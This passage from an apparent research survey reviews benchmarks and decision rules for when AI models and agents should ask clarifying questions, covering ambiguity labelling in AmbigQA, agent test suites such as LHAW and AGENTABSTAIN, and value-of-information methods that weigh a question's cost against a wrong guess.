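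Agents also guess when a mistake could damage a running system. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tests five agent configurations on 69 groups of tasks in managing live software, based on real incidents. The instructions vary in how clearly they state the aim, what the agent should act on, and how much damage a mistake could do. Agents acted on the wrong thing mainly because the target was unclear. Signs that a mistake would be more damaging had only a weak effect.

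### Training a model to ask

Elfeki and colleagues also trained a language model, Qwen3-32B, to ask better questions. It received 0.3 points for each question that targeted a blocker and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of a task, it received a further reward equal to the share of blockers it had found. This scheme strongly encourages questions, because even without the final reward, the model gains points overall if more than one in four of its questions targets a blocker.

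They trained one version on 120 database tasks and another on 120 software tasks, then tested each on 30 unseen tasks of both kinds.

| Test tasks | Measure | Before training | Trained on the same kind of task | Trained on the other kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | Ask-F1 | 18% | 46% | 30% |
| Database | Pass@3 | 11% | 24% | Not stated |
| Software | Ask-F1 | 4% | 21% | 12% |
| Software | Pass@3 | 1% | 7% | Not stated |

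Precision and recall both improved, so the model didn't just ask more questions at random. The gains in pass@3 amount to about four more database tasks and two more software tasks solved, too few to conclude much about task completion.

Elfeki and colleagues concluded from the improvement on the other kind of task that the model had learned a general ability to detect uncertainty it could not resolve alone. It may also have learned something simpler, such as being more willing to ask or wording questions so that the tool recognises them. Either would help on any HiL-Bench task, since every one contains blockers. Testing the model on tasks with no missing information, where it should ask no questions, would help to separate these explanations.

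### Scoring understanding apart from the finished software

An agent that obtains an answer can still misunderstand it or fail to carry it out. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures these steps separately with 100 tasks based on Upwork freelance jobs that each paid at least $4,000. The agent first questions a simulated client without a limit. The researchers then make two copies of the conversation. In one, the agent builds the software without further help and passes only if every acceptance test succeeds. In the other, it answers questions about what the client wants, and a judge model scores each answer 1, 0.5 or 0. The copies are separate so that the judge's questions can't reveal a missed requirement to the agent building the software.

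GPT-6 Astra did best of the nine models, with an average of 87.5% for its answers and 67% of its software passing. Claude Opus 5 scored 84.0% and 63%. GLM-5.3 Flash, the weakest at building software, scored 73.2% and 39%. The software scores are lower partly because tasks have about five requirements on average, and failing any one of them fails the task.

For two models, Li and colleagues compared three conditions like those in Ambig-SWE.

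| Model | No questions | After asking | Complete requirements | Lost points recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% | 62% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% | 52% |

Guessing is much less likely to succeed on these tasks than on Ambig-SWE's. Even without asking, GPT-5.6 Luna scored about 41% on the questions about requirements, presumably by using the initial request and the files, but that partial understanding was rarely enough to produce working software.

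The two scores usually agree but can differ on individual requirements. When a model explained a requirement correctly, its software met that requirement 86% to 91% of the time, compared with 34% to 68% when the explanation was wrong. For example, one agent didn't mention what a filter should do when nothing matched, but its code handled that case correctly. Models also gave wrong answers to questions on 3% to 6% of the initially hidden requirements that the client had fully explained. A test that counts only the information an agent obtains would score these requirements as successes.

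SWE-Clar instructs agents to clarify the important details, so it doesn't show whether they would choose to ask. It also ends the conversation before any coding starts, because clients can't always be available during a long project. In the real client conversations behind the tasks, an average of 69% of the requirements missing from the first request came up in the first quarter of the conversation. The other 31% came up later, when some freelancers had probably already started work.

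## How do testers know that a question was needed?

To count missed and unnecessary questions, a test needs labels showing which requests called for a question. Testers produce these labels in several ways, all of which mislabel some requests. Some ask annotators whether a request has more than one answer. Others delete a detail from a clear request, and may then run agents on the edited request to see whether they fail. Others build problems in which they can prove what is missing.

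### When annotators find several answers

Two studies each drew 1,000 questions at random from AmbigQA but described their samples very differently. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, 575 of the questions were ambiguous and 425 were not. Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu (2024), in *Do LLMs Understand Ambiguity in Text?*, call all 1,000 of their questions ambiguous, although they report that 879 had one factual answer, 70 had two, 20 had three and the rest had more.

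Chance can't explain this gap. Keluskar and colleagues sampled the training questions, and Min and colleagues found a single answer for 53% of them. A random sample of 1,000 should therefore contain about 530 such questions, give or take 30.

The most likely explanation is that Keluskar and colleagues counted a different set of answers. Each AmbigQA entry contains its annotators' answers and the answer from Natural Questions, the older dataset that supplied the queries. In an example entry on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, the question is "When did the Simpsons first air on television?" The annotators gave two dates: 19 April 1987 for the first animated short, shown on *The Tracey Ullman Show*, and 17 December 1989 for the first half-hour episode. The Natural Questions answer is the 1989 date alone. Most questions, ambiguous or not, would have one answer if only the Natural Questions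 answers were counted. Keluskar and colleagues don't say which answers they counted, but they compare the annotators' answers with a separate "ground truth", which fits this explanation. If it is right, about half of their "ambiguous" questions had only one answer in AmbigQA, and a model that replied "1987" to the Simpsons question lost marks for a valid answer.

The figure of 575 is also slightly high. Min and colleagues found several answers for 47% of the training questions, 51% of the development questions and 56% of the test questions. The test set's share would fit the figure, but the dataset's GitHub page offers only the training and development files. The difference may come from how researchers count disagreements between annotators. A development question can have more than one accepted annotation, and Min and colleagues used the one with the fewest answers. If one annotator found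 a single answer and another found three, they counted the question as having one. Counting a question as ambiguous when any annotator found several answers gives a higher share. Su and Cardie also report 4.3 rewrites per ambiguous question, while Min and colleagues' averages imply about 3.2. Adding together several annotators' rewrites would explain this difference too.

Some AmbigQA annotations are also incomplete or wrong. Tang and colleagues built AmbigQA-HQ, a set of 100 questions, most of them from AmbigQA, with more reliable annotations. They asked GPT-5.5 to list every plausible answer to each question, then compared its list with the reference answers, counting only those it could give when the intended reading was spelled out. Its F1 was 68% on the curated set and 47% on 1,000 ordinary AmbigQA questions. They think annotation errors caused most of the gap, although a hand-picked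 set may also be easier.

### Several answers that do not conflict

Even if testers correctly list every answer to a question, finding several may not mean that a model should ask for clarification. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is Not Ambiguity*, define a question as ambiguous only if its valid answers can't all be true under a single interpretation. "What is the capital of Georgia?" is ambiguous because Tbilisi and Atlanta are the capitals of different places. "Where is the Colosseum?" is not ambiguous, because "Rome", "Italy" and "Europe" are all correct at once.

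Their labelling rules treat several answers as one interpretation in three situations:

- The answers are items in one list, such as the filming locations of a *Pirates of the Caribbean* film.
- They describe the same thing in more or less detail, such as the peak, state and country where the oldest bristlecone pine grows.
- They are aspects of the same thing, such as the band and the vocalist for "Who sings A Crazy Little Thing Called Love?"

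Lee and colleagues applied these rules to 1,679 AmbigQA questions. They changed 206 labels from ambiguous to unambiguous and 15 from unambiguous to ambiguous. Their final counts imply that 605 of the questions were originally labelled ambiguous, so they rejected about a third of those labels. A test that used the original labels would penalise a model for answering the 206 questions directly.

Some automatic methods have the same problem. They give a model the same question many times and treat varied answers as a sign of ambiguity. But "How should I organize my desk?" has many acceptable answers. Answers can also vary because the model hasn't learned the correct one and generates a different made-up answer each time. With Qwen2.5-14B, one such method had an F1 of 50% on ambiguous factual questions but only 2% on clear ones, because it classified almost every question as ambiguous.

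Lee and colleagues built a detector, ARCHIVE, that looks for contradictions instead. A language model writes up to ten candidate answers, and a second model estimates whether each answer contradicts each of the others. A small classifier then uses the pattern of contradictions to tell ambiguous questions from clear ones. A single invented answer contradicts the rest, which still agree with each other, while two real readings of the question produce contradictions throughout the set. ARCHIVE scored 61% on the ambiguous questions and 86% on the clear ones. Lee and colleagues trained it on their own labels, so part of its advantage may come from learning how they label questions.

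The Simpsons question is hard to classify under Lee and colleagues' definition. They label it ambiguous because the short and the half-hour show have different dates. But under their guidelines, two answers count as one if a single response can include both without making either incorrect, irrelevant or misleading. "The first short aired in 1987 and the first full episode in 1989" seems to do that. Two of the researchers gave the same label to 88% of 150 questions, but 50 of the 150 were broken queries such as "what is the", which are easy to recognise, so they may have agreed less often on questions like the Simpsons one.

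### Running agents on the edited task

When testers delete a detail from a clear request, they know what answer the simulated user should give. But the agent may not need that answer, as the card-stack problem in *ClarifyCodeBench* showed. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) therefore ran agents on each edited task before labelling it.

They started with tasks that agents could complete, or at least make good progress on, from the full instructions. A language model divided each request into separate details and scored how much each one mattered and how easily an agent could guess it. Its formula for choosing details was:

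priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

Each score is 0, 0.5 or 1, so a vital detail that nobody could guess has a priority of 1. Pu and colleagues deleted one or two details, ran agents on the task several times and compared the results.

| Label | What happened in the trial runs | Tasks in the final set |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome-critical | Every run failed | 121 |
| Divergent | At least one run succeeded, but the runs ended differently | 94 |
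| Benign | Every run reached the same successful result | 70 |

They also removed edits that had created a different but clear task. For example, deleting the age range from "find all users aged 18 to 34" leaves "find all users". An agent that does this fails the original checks, but it has no reason to ask anything.

The results before selection are a better guide to how often a deletion makes a question necessary, because Pu and colleagues chose the proportions in the final set of 285. Of 233 edited tasks from TheAgentCompany, a simulated software firm, 146 were outcome-critical, 54 divergent, 15 benign and 18 new tasks. In the last three groups, 37% of the total, the agents either sometimes succeeded without the deleted detail or had a new task that was clear. A tester who relied on deletion alone would have labelled these as needing a question too.

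A task is labeled "outcome-critical" when agents failed it in the trials, which doesn't prove that they couldn't succeed without the missing detail. An agent that guesses correctly 30% of the time will still fail three runs in a row about a third of the time (0.7³ = 34%), and a different model may do better. Of the 100 edited software tasks, 31 were outcome-critical, yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 79 of the 100 in at least one of three attempts, with nobody to ask. Even if it solved all 69 of the other tasks, it must have solved at least 10 outcome-critical ones.

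### What the questions recovered and cost

Pu and colleagues then gave agents a simulated user who answered questions about the deleted details and, when asked about anything else, told them to use their best judgement. The table shows the results on 100 tasks from MCP-Atlas, a test of how well agents use software tools. Half of these tasks were outcome-critical. The pass rates are pass@3, as for HiL-Bench.

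| Model | Complete request | Edited, no user | Edited, with user | Runs with a question | Lost points recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% | 67% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% | 43% |

GPT-5.2 asked in almost every run but recovered no more than the two Claude models. Among runs that included a question, a judge model found unnecessary questions in 38% of GPT-5.2's and 15% of Claude Opus 4.5's. On the tasks from the simulated firm, letting models ask raised pass rates by only 4 to 7 points.

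The benefit of having a user also depended on the kind of detail deleted. When the detail was background context, Claude Opus 4.5 passed 92% of the MCP-Atlas tasks without a user, and having one made no difference. When the detail was a constraint, it passed 37% without a user and 78% with one.

Pu and colleagues tested how agents respond to the burden that questions place on users by telling Claude Sonnet 4.5 different things about the user's time. When told that the user was a busy executive, the model asked 124 questions in 300 runs, and its average score for partial progress was 16.7 points higher than when it had no user to ask. With no description of the user's time, it asked 186 questions and gained 23.3 points. When told that the user was waiting to help, it asked 266 and gained 25.6. The first 62 extra questions came with another 6.6 points, and the next 80 with only 2.3. Pu and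 colleagues didn't estimate how much the interruptions would burden a real user.

### Proving that a fact is missing

*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) represents each problem as a set of variables, the rules connecting them, the values already known and a target to work out. A problem is underspecified, and so needs a question, if the rules and known values don't determine the target. This label doesn't depend on annotators' opinions or on how well an agent guesses. In the underspecified problems used, learning one more value is enough to work out the target.

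One of their examples is "Janet had some eggs and ate one. How many eggs does she have now?", which becomes:

eggs now = eggs at the start − eggs eaten

eggs eaten = 1

If Janet started with 12 eggs and ate one, she has 11 left, and if she started with 6, she has 5. Both starting numbers fit the request but give different answers, so the request is missing information. Knowing the starting number would settle the answer, so the model should ask for it. The model chooses from a list: ask how many eggs Janet started with, ask how many she ate, or ask nothing. The second choice is wrong because the request already gives that number.

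The planning problems also include cases where information is missing but no question is needed. The model has to find the shortest way to rearrange some blocks, but it is given only part of their starting arrangement. If the shortest plan is the same for every possible starting arrangement, the correct choice is "No questions needed".

The results below show how often each model chose a correct option without worked examples. Li and colleagues tested the models between June 2024 and March 2025, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

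| Model | Maths word problems | Logic | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 91.3% | 49.9% | 42.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 84.7% | 37.4% | 47.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91.3% | 30.1% | 7.5% |
| GPT-4o | 86.8% | 27.4% | 24.5% |

A simple search program that worked through up to ten steps chose correctly on 99.8% of the logic problems and 93.9% of the planning problems, so the answers can be derived from the information given. The maths problems were probably easier because they had fewer variables and needed shorter chains of reasoning.

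Li and colleagues also checked whether the models failed because they couldn't do the underlying reasoning. They kept only the problems that a model could solve after receiving the missing fact. Accuracy at choosing the question rose on the planning problems but hardly changed on the logic problems. They conclude that finding the missing fact is a separate difficulty. The logic result is weaker evidence than it appears. The answers were true or false, and a problem counted as solvable if the model solved just one completed version of it.

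The proof applies to the equations, and someone has to translate the request into them first. For the maths problems, Li and colleagues discarded any that annotators found ambiguous or interpreted differently from the original answer. This removes requests where people would disagree about whether to ask. The proof also assumes that the user wants a number, but "One fewer than she started with" is a correct reply to the egg question and would be enough in some conversations. Finally, the proof needs a complete list of variables and rules, which few everyday requests include.

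### Pairing each case with one where the agent should act

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pairs every task on which an agent should stop with a nearly identical one on which it should act, to catch agents that always do one or the other. The 263 pairs run in 42 simulated software environments, and the tasks in each pair differ by one change to the request, the environment or the tools. In one task, the agent must confirm that a policy document is the approved 2024 version and then write a briefing from it. The file's details list the version as 2024, but the official register lists it as 2025, so the agent should stop and report the mismatch. In the matching task, the records agree, so the agent should write the briefing.

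The main score is the share of pairs in which the agent gets both tasks right. An agent that always acts or always stops scores 0%. An agent that stops at random with probability p, regardless of the task, gets both right with probability p × (1 − p), which is at most 25%.

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the 17 models, with 59.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%. The average was 45.7%. Models were right on 81% of the tasks where they should act but only 59% of those where they should stop. Gemini was right more often than Claude when it should act (90.5% versus 76.5%) but less often when it should stop (65.4% versus 79.0%).

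These scores cover more than clarifying questions. Only two of the eight categories, missing details and ambiguous actions, are mainly about unclear requests. Others include broken tools and risks that appear during the work. An agent can stop by asking a question or by refusing, so a correct result doesn't mean it asked a useful question. Gemini 3.1 Pro got both tasks right in 69% of the pairs with a missing detail but only 33% of those with an ambiguous action.

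Pairing tasks exposes a model that always acts or always stops, but it doesn't show that each task is labeled correctly. An automated system wrote the tasks and checked that the "act" version could be completed. For the "stop" version, it had a language model look for reasons why stopping might be wrong. Three people then reviewed 100 pairs and judged 94% to 98% of them well designed. At that rate, about 5 to 16 of the 263 pairs would have a flaw. In 16 pairs, nearly every model completed the "act" task, but at most one stopped correctly on the "stop" task. These may be the hardest pairs, but some may be mislabeled.

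### Where the labels still disagree

Most people who ask when *The Simpsons* first aired probably mean the half-hour show. Under Lee and colleagues' label, a model that replies "17 December 1989" should have asked a clarifying question. Tang and colleagues' rule depends on what the model knows, and it also calls for a question if the model knows both dates. They acknowledge that this gives every reading equal weight. Ta and colleagues instead discard requests with one overwhelmingly dominant reading. Deciding whether a question was needed here would require evidence of how many users mean each thing, which AmbigQA's annotators didn't collect.

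A user may also leave out a detail because any choice will do. Someone who asks for a summary without giving a length may be happy with one page or two. But when a tester deletes the length from a request, the automatic checks may still require the original length, and an agent that chooses another one fails. LHAW's trial runs don't solve this problem, because they measure success against the original task. Zhou's planning tasks come closer to solving it by including facts that don't affect the best plan, so a question about one of them is clearly unnecessary.

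The third disagreement is about answers that an agent could find for itself. HiL-Bench's rules exclude them, while LHAW would usually label such a task benign if every agent found the answer. But the benign label doesn't show whether an agent looked in the right file or made the same lucky guess every time. Testers would have to read the record of each run to find out, and they would still have to decide how much searching an agent should do before it asks.

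Whether a question was needed also depends on the model. Tang and colleagues found that larger models generally know more of the valid answers to an ambiguous question, so by their rule a stronger model should ask for clarification on more factual questions. In agent tasks, a stronger model may need to ask less, because it can infer or look up more of the missing information. A fixed label can therefore become wrong in either direction as models improve. When Tang and colleagues based the labels on what each model knew, most of the existing ambiguity-detection methods they tested did little better than guessing, although earlier work had found that these methods did well with ordinary labels. For agent tasks, testers can at least repeat the runs without a user for each new model and check which tasks it still fails.

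## How should an unnecessary question be weighed against a wrong assumption?

Even with perfect labels, testers have to decide how much each kind of error matters. A model that asks more readily will usually miss fewer necessary questions but ask more unnecessary ones, so whether it is better depends on how much trouble each error causes the user.

### The cost rule for one request

Suppose a model's best guess about what the user means is right with probability p, and a wrong guess costs the user L. If the model acts on its guess, the expected cost is (1 − p)L. If it asks first, the user pays c to read and answer the question, and the reply settles the matter with probability q. Otherwise the model falls back on the same guess. Asking is cheaper when

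c + (1 − q)(1 − p)L < (1 − p)L

which simplifies to

q(1 − p)L > c

An unnecessary question and a wrong assumption can be compared in any common unit, such as seconds of the user's time. Suppose a user asks for a short email without giving the tone, and the model estimates a 70% chance that it should be formal. A wrong draft wastes 60 seconds of the user's time, a question takes 20 seconds, and 90% of replies make the right tone clear. Asking saves an expected 0.9 × 0.3 × 60, or about 16 seconds, less than the 20 seconds the question takes, so the model should write the draft.

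Suppose the user tells an agent to delete some old backups, and the agent is 98% sure which folder is meant. Deleting the wrong one would permanently destroy ten hours of work, or 36,000 seconds. Asking saves an expected 0.9 × 0.02 × 36,000 = 648 seconds, more than thirty times the time lost to the question. The agent should therefore ask, even though it is much surer of its guess than the model writing the email. The formula understates the case for asking here, because an agent that gets an unhelpful reply can leave the files alone.

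The rule is equivalent to guessing when confidence exceeds 1 − c/(qL). This threshold is 63% for the email and 99.94% for the deletion, so no single threshold suits both.

The rule is an application of "value of information", an idea from decision theory. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces it to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966, and notes that Rao and Daumé used it in 2018 to rank clarifying questions. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) proposes that people decide in a similar way, asking when their best available action risks a large loss compared with what they could achieve with full information. On this account, people have reason to ask only when they are uncertain and a mistake would matter.

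An ambiguous request may not be worth asking about. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) found that people seldom asked for clarification when language was ambiguous, and that most of the ambiguities seemed to be deliberate shortcuts. The study did not measure whether asking would have helped.

### Two models with almost the same accuracy

The usual scores leave these costs out. Take two invented models that each receive the same 100 requests, of which 40 need a question.

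| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear requests it asked about, out of 40 | 36 | 16 |
| Clear requests it asked about, out of 60 | 24 | 3 |
| Accuracy | 72% | 73% |
| Precision | 60% | 84% |
| Recall | 90% | 40% |
| F1 | 0.72 | 0.54 |

The models have about the same accuracy, but model A has a much higher F1. To compare their total losses, let c be the loss from each question and L the loss from each wrong assumption. Suppose that every reply helps, and that half of the unclear requests go wrong when the model doesn't ask. Model A asks 60 questions and misses four unclear requests, of which two go wrong, so its total loss is 60c + 2L. Model B asks 19 questions and misses 24 unclear requests, of which 12 go wrong, so its total loss is 19c + 12L. Model A has the lower loss only when L is more than 4.1 times c.

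If users lose 20 seconds to each question and 60 seconds to each wrong assumption, they lose 22 minutes in total with model A and 18 with model B. If they lose ten minutes to each wrong assumption instead, the totals are 40 minutes with model A and 126 with model B.

The comparison should also include two simpler policies, never asking (a total loss of 20L) and always asking (a total loss of 100c). Each of the four policies has the lowest total loss for some range of values of L and c.

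| Cost of a wrong assumption | Cheapest policy |
|---|---|
| Less than 2.4c | Never ask |
| 2.4c to 4.1c | Model B |
| 4.1c to 20c | Model A |
| More than 20c | Always ask |

A tester who ranks these models by accuracy implicitly assumes that a wrong assumption is four times as harmful as a question. An unnecessary question causes a loss of c. A missed question causes an average loss of L/2 but avoids the c that asking would have added, so its net loss is L/2 − c. Accuracy gives the two errors equal weight, which is correct only if their losses are equal, and that happens when L = 4c.

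F1 doesn't even weight the two errors at a fixed ratio. If model A missed one more question, its F1 would fall by 0.013, and if it asked one more unnecessary question, its F1 would fall by 0.007, so the missed question counts about 1.8 times as much. For model B, the ratio is about 2.8. This ratio depends on how well the model already scores, not on the user. Ask-F1, the version that HiL-Bench applies to blockers, has the same problem.

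Both scores also change with the share of unclear requests. The next table keeps each model's behaviour the same: model A asks a question for 90% of unclear requests and 40% of clear ones, and model B does so for 40% of unclear requests and 5% of clear ones.

| Unclear requests per 100 | Accuracy, A and B | F1, A and B | A is cheaper when L exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 63%, 90% | 0.33, 0.43 | 14.6c |
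| 40 | 72%, 73% | 0.72, 0.54 | 4.1c |
| 70 | 81%, 57% | 0.87, 0.56 | 2.6c |

Model B leads on both F1 and accuracy with 10 unclear requests but trails on both with 70. It makes sense that the break-even cost changes too, because model A asks more unnecessary questions when most requests are clear. But testers often choose the mix for convenience, such as equal numbers of clear and unclear requests. To estimate costs in actual use, they would need to know what share of real users' requests are unclear.

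### Ranking requests under a limited budget

*Clarify When Necessary* (Zhang and Choi, 2023; revised 2025) limits how many questions a model may ask, rather than assigning a penalty to each one. The model gets a clarifying question and the user's answer for the 10%, 20% or 30% of requests where it predicts clarification will help most, and answers the rest directly. The final score measures its performance on all requests.

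A budget for questions is closely related to a threshold c, the minimum value a question must have to be worth asking. With a threshold, a model should ask the most valuable questions first and stop when the next one is worth less than c, so each budget corresponds to some value of c. However, a fixed budget makes the model ask as many questions about a clear set of requests as about an unclear one, which a fixed threshold does not require.

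To test only the decision to ask, Zhang and Choi gave GPT-3.5 the possible readings and had it write the clarifying questions and answers. The three tasks were answering AmbigQA's questions, translating English sentences into French, and natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither). One inference item is about whether a cake "so dry, it was like eating sand" was inedible, which depends on whether "inedible" means unpleasant or unsafe to eat.

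They first measured how much clarification helped when models received it for every request. On AmbigQA, it raised GPT-3's accuracy by 18.1 percentage points, from 22.7% to 40.8%, when every reading counted equally. When they instead took the intended reading from the answers in Natural Questions, which should be closer to what people usually mean, the gain was 10.0 points, from 51.8% to 61.8%. Clarification helps less when most users mean the same thing, because the model's first guess is more often right.

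Their own method for ranking requests, Intent-Sim, estimates how uncertain the model is about the user's reply:

1. The model writes one clarifying question about the request.
2. It then plays the user and generates ten replies to that question.
3. A second model groups the replies that mean the same thing.
4. The method calculates the entropy of the groups, H = −Σ sᵢ log₂ sᵢ, where sᵢ is the share of replies in group i. A higher value means more uncertainty, so the request ranks higher.

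For the sentence "There, on the trunk", 60% of the simulated replies meant the back of a car and 40% meant a storage chest, so the entropy is 0.97, close to the maximum of 1 for two groups. For "How many Grammy Awards does Whitney Houston have?", 80% meant awards she had won and 20% meant nominations, so the entropy is 0.72. The model should therefore ask about the trunk first.

Zhang and Choi compared Intent-Sim with three other ways of ranking requests: the model's confidence in its answer, its own judgement of whether a follow-up question is needed, and the entropy of its sampled answers. They scored each ranking by AUROC, the probability that a request that would benefit from clarification ranks above one that wouldn't. Random ranking scores 0.5. The last column gives the share of the possible gain that Intent-Sim achieved with budgets of 10%, 20% and 30%. Choosing requests at random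 would achieve a share about equal to the budget.

| Task and model | Intent-Sim AUROC | Best other AUROC | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, GPT-3 | 0.512 | 0.547 | 13%, 21%, 24% |
| Inference, Llama 2 7B | 0.531 | 0.477 | 24%, 24%, 15% |
| Inference, Llama 2 13B | 0.544 | 0.526 | 14%, 23%, 32% |
| Questions, GPT-3 | 0.628 | 0.625 | 17%, 29%, 49% |
| Questions, Llama 2 7B | 0.501 | 0.532 | 6%, 19%, 26% |
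| Questions, Llama 2 13B | 0.570 | 0.552 | 11%, 17%, 37% |

Intent-Sim had the highest AUROC in four of the six settings, but most of its scores were close to chance. With the 30% budget, it did worse than random selection in three settings. The models tested are very old, so the testing method is now more useful than the results.

Entropy is also an imperfect guide to the value of a clarifying question, because it measures uncertainty about the user's reply, not how much the reply would change the answer. A model asked "Did Ronaldo ever play for Real Madrid?" may have no idea whether the user means Cristiano Ronaldo or the Brazilian Ronaldo, so the entropy is high. But both played for Real Madrid, so the answer is yes whichever one the user means.

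### Estimating what the reply would change

The method in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, called REVOIR, estimates how much a reply would improve the final answer. On ambiguous factual questions, it works as follows:

1. The model lists five things the user might mean and rates how well each fits the conversation. The ratings, scaled to add up to 1, serve as probabilities.
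2. It writes an answer and scores it from 0 to 1 against each possible meaning. The weighted average, minus any cost to the user, is the value of answering now.
3. It writes five possible clarifying questions. For each one, it simulates the reply that a user with each meaning would give, updates the probabilities, and writes and scores a new answer. The average score, minus the cost of the question and the reply, is the value of asking.
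4. It asks the best question if that is worth more than answering now.

Suppose a user asks how many goals Ronaldo scored for his country, and the model thinks there is a 60% chance the user means Cristiano and a 40% chance they mean the Brazilian. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, answering "146", for Cristiano, has an expected score of 0.6. Asking "Which Ronaldo?" first would raise that to 1, a gain of 0.4 before any deduction for inconveniencing the user. For the Real Madrid question, "yes" is right for either player, so asking which one adds nothing.

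The penalty depends on message length. Reading and writing carry no penalty up to word limits that the user sets. Beyond a limit, the penalty rises steadily, reaching 1 at twice the limit. A user who dislikes long exchanges can set low limits.

The researchers tested REVOIR on CondAmbigQA's questions with a simulated user. They compared it with other methods, including REIGN, which differs only in valuing a question by how much it reduces uncertainty. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B when its first answer was final.

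| Method | Questions per request | Answer score |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 0 | 0.495 |
| REVOIR, lowest word limits | 1.94 | 0.537 |
| REVOIR, highest word limits | 5.57 | 0.553 |
| REIGN, lowest word limits | 1.96 | 0.526 |
| REIGN, highest word limits | 9.06 | 0.536 |
| Prompt to reason, then ask or answer | 3.80 | 0.541 |
| Same prompt, choosing from 20 samples | 5.63 | 0.564 |
| Rephrase the correct answer | 0 | 0.619 |

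REVOIR scored higher than REIGN at each word limit, which supports valuing questions by how much they improve the answer. But the gains from asking were small. REVOIR's questions raised the score by about 0.022 each at the lowest word limits, and the extra questions asked at the highest limits added only about 0.004 each. A user who would give up more than 0.022 of a perfect score to avoid a question would be better off with direct answers than with REVOIR or REIGN.

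The researchers subtracted α points for every question and compared the best version of each clarifying method across a range of α values, so that readers could make this kind of comparison themselves. REVOIR scored highest when α was above 0.008. Below that, choosing from many samples scored higher, though 20 samples used more than three times as much text as REVOIR.

REVOIR also asked less when the user could correct a wrong answer. With the highest word limits, its questions fell from 5.57 to 2.58, with 1.27 corrections, and its answers scored slightly higher. REIGN still asked 8.53 questions. With the lowest limits, however, REVOIR's combined questions and corrections rose slightly, from 1.94 to 2.24.

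The second test was ADAPT, a simulated kitchen where an assistant prepares meals for users with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56% of the preferences of users it had not seen, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask. It also did about six points better than an assistant that always asked. That lead probably comes from the examples or from better use of the replies, because each question lowered the score by only 0.0005 points, too little for asking less to explain the lead by itself. Without the examples, REVOIR did about as well as the assistant that always asked, with one eleventh of the questions, which is better evidence about when to ask.

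### When the estimates are wrong

A method based on the cost rule can fail if the model misjudges its own uncertainty. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a similar method on guessing games with different stakes. Identifying one of 100 animals was worth 1 point, and diagnosing one of 15 diseases was worth 10. With the same penalty per question, the method asked more questions before diagnosing a disease than before naming an animal.

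They then varied the penalty for asking a question. The table shows how Gemini 2.5 Flash scored on the two games with the method and with the best alternative, which they chose after trying nine settings.

| Cost per question | Best alternative | Value-of-information method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | 0 | −0.96 |

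When the penalty for asking was highest, the method did worse than never asking, which was the best alternative. With accurate estimates, it should on average do at least as well as never asking, because it can always choose not to ask. It probably overestimated how much its questions would help. Dong and colleagues found that the models' probabilities were reasonably accurate for animals but less so for diagnoses, where mistakes mattered ten times as much.

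One response is to leave probability out of the decision. Under the standard in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026), agents that change records must look up the missing detail or ask, whatever the chance of a mix-up. In the cost rule, this means setting L so high that no realistic level of confidence justifies a guess. The standard protects users from an overconfident agent, but it would produce many needless questions if testers applied it to email drafts.

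### Equal penalties or weights that depend on the stakes

The case for penalising both errors equally is that testers don't have to make up weights. They seldom know how much a question burdens a user, and if they can choose the weights, they can favour a particular model. Equal penalties also make it easy to compare results across tests.

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) measures how selective a model is by subtracting its false-positive rate on clear requests from its recall on ambiguous ones. Model A would score 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50 and model B 0.40 − 0.05 = 0.35, regardless of the share of ambiguous requests. Liu and colleagues' score for pairs of tasks also weights the two errors equally, because a model fails the pair if it makes either one.

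Selectivity scores that give equal weight to the rates of missed and unnecessary questions still weight individual errors unequally when the numbers of clear and unclear requests differ. With 40 unclear requests and 60 clear ones, each missed question lowers the score by 1/40 and each unnecessary one by 1/60, so a missed question counts 1.5 times as much. With 10 unclear requests and 90 clear ones, it counts nine times as much.

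Equal weights may not suit training either. The model in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* was trained to ask questions using a bonus that treated unnecessary questions and wrong assumptions differently. Without the bonus, its recall fell sharply and about twice as many of its clarifying turns failed. In many of the failed turns, it answered its own question or restated the request without asking anything.

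The argument for weighting the two errors by their stakes is that users don't experience them as equal. OpenAI (2025) takes this view in its Model Spec, where it tells its models to weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question. Its example of a wrong assumption is sending an ex a message meant for the user's spouse. Anthropic similarly tells its Claude models to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous, but it considers asking more than necessary on simple agentic tasks a fault.

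The burden of a question also depends on the user. Pu and colleagues varied what they told an agent about the user's time, and their results can be used to estimate how much each question helped. When the agent was told the user was busy, each question it asked added progress worth about 0.40 of a completed task. With no description of the user, it asked more questions, and each additional one added about 0.32. When told the user was waiting, it asked still more, but each of those added only about 0.09. Someone who would give up a fifth of a task to avoid a question should therefore prefer the agent that received no description. These figures are rough because they compare separate runs.

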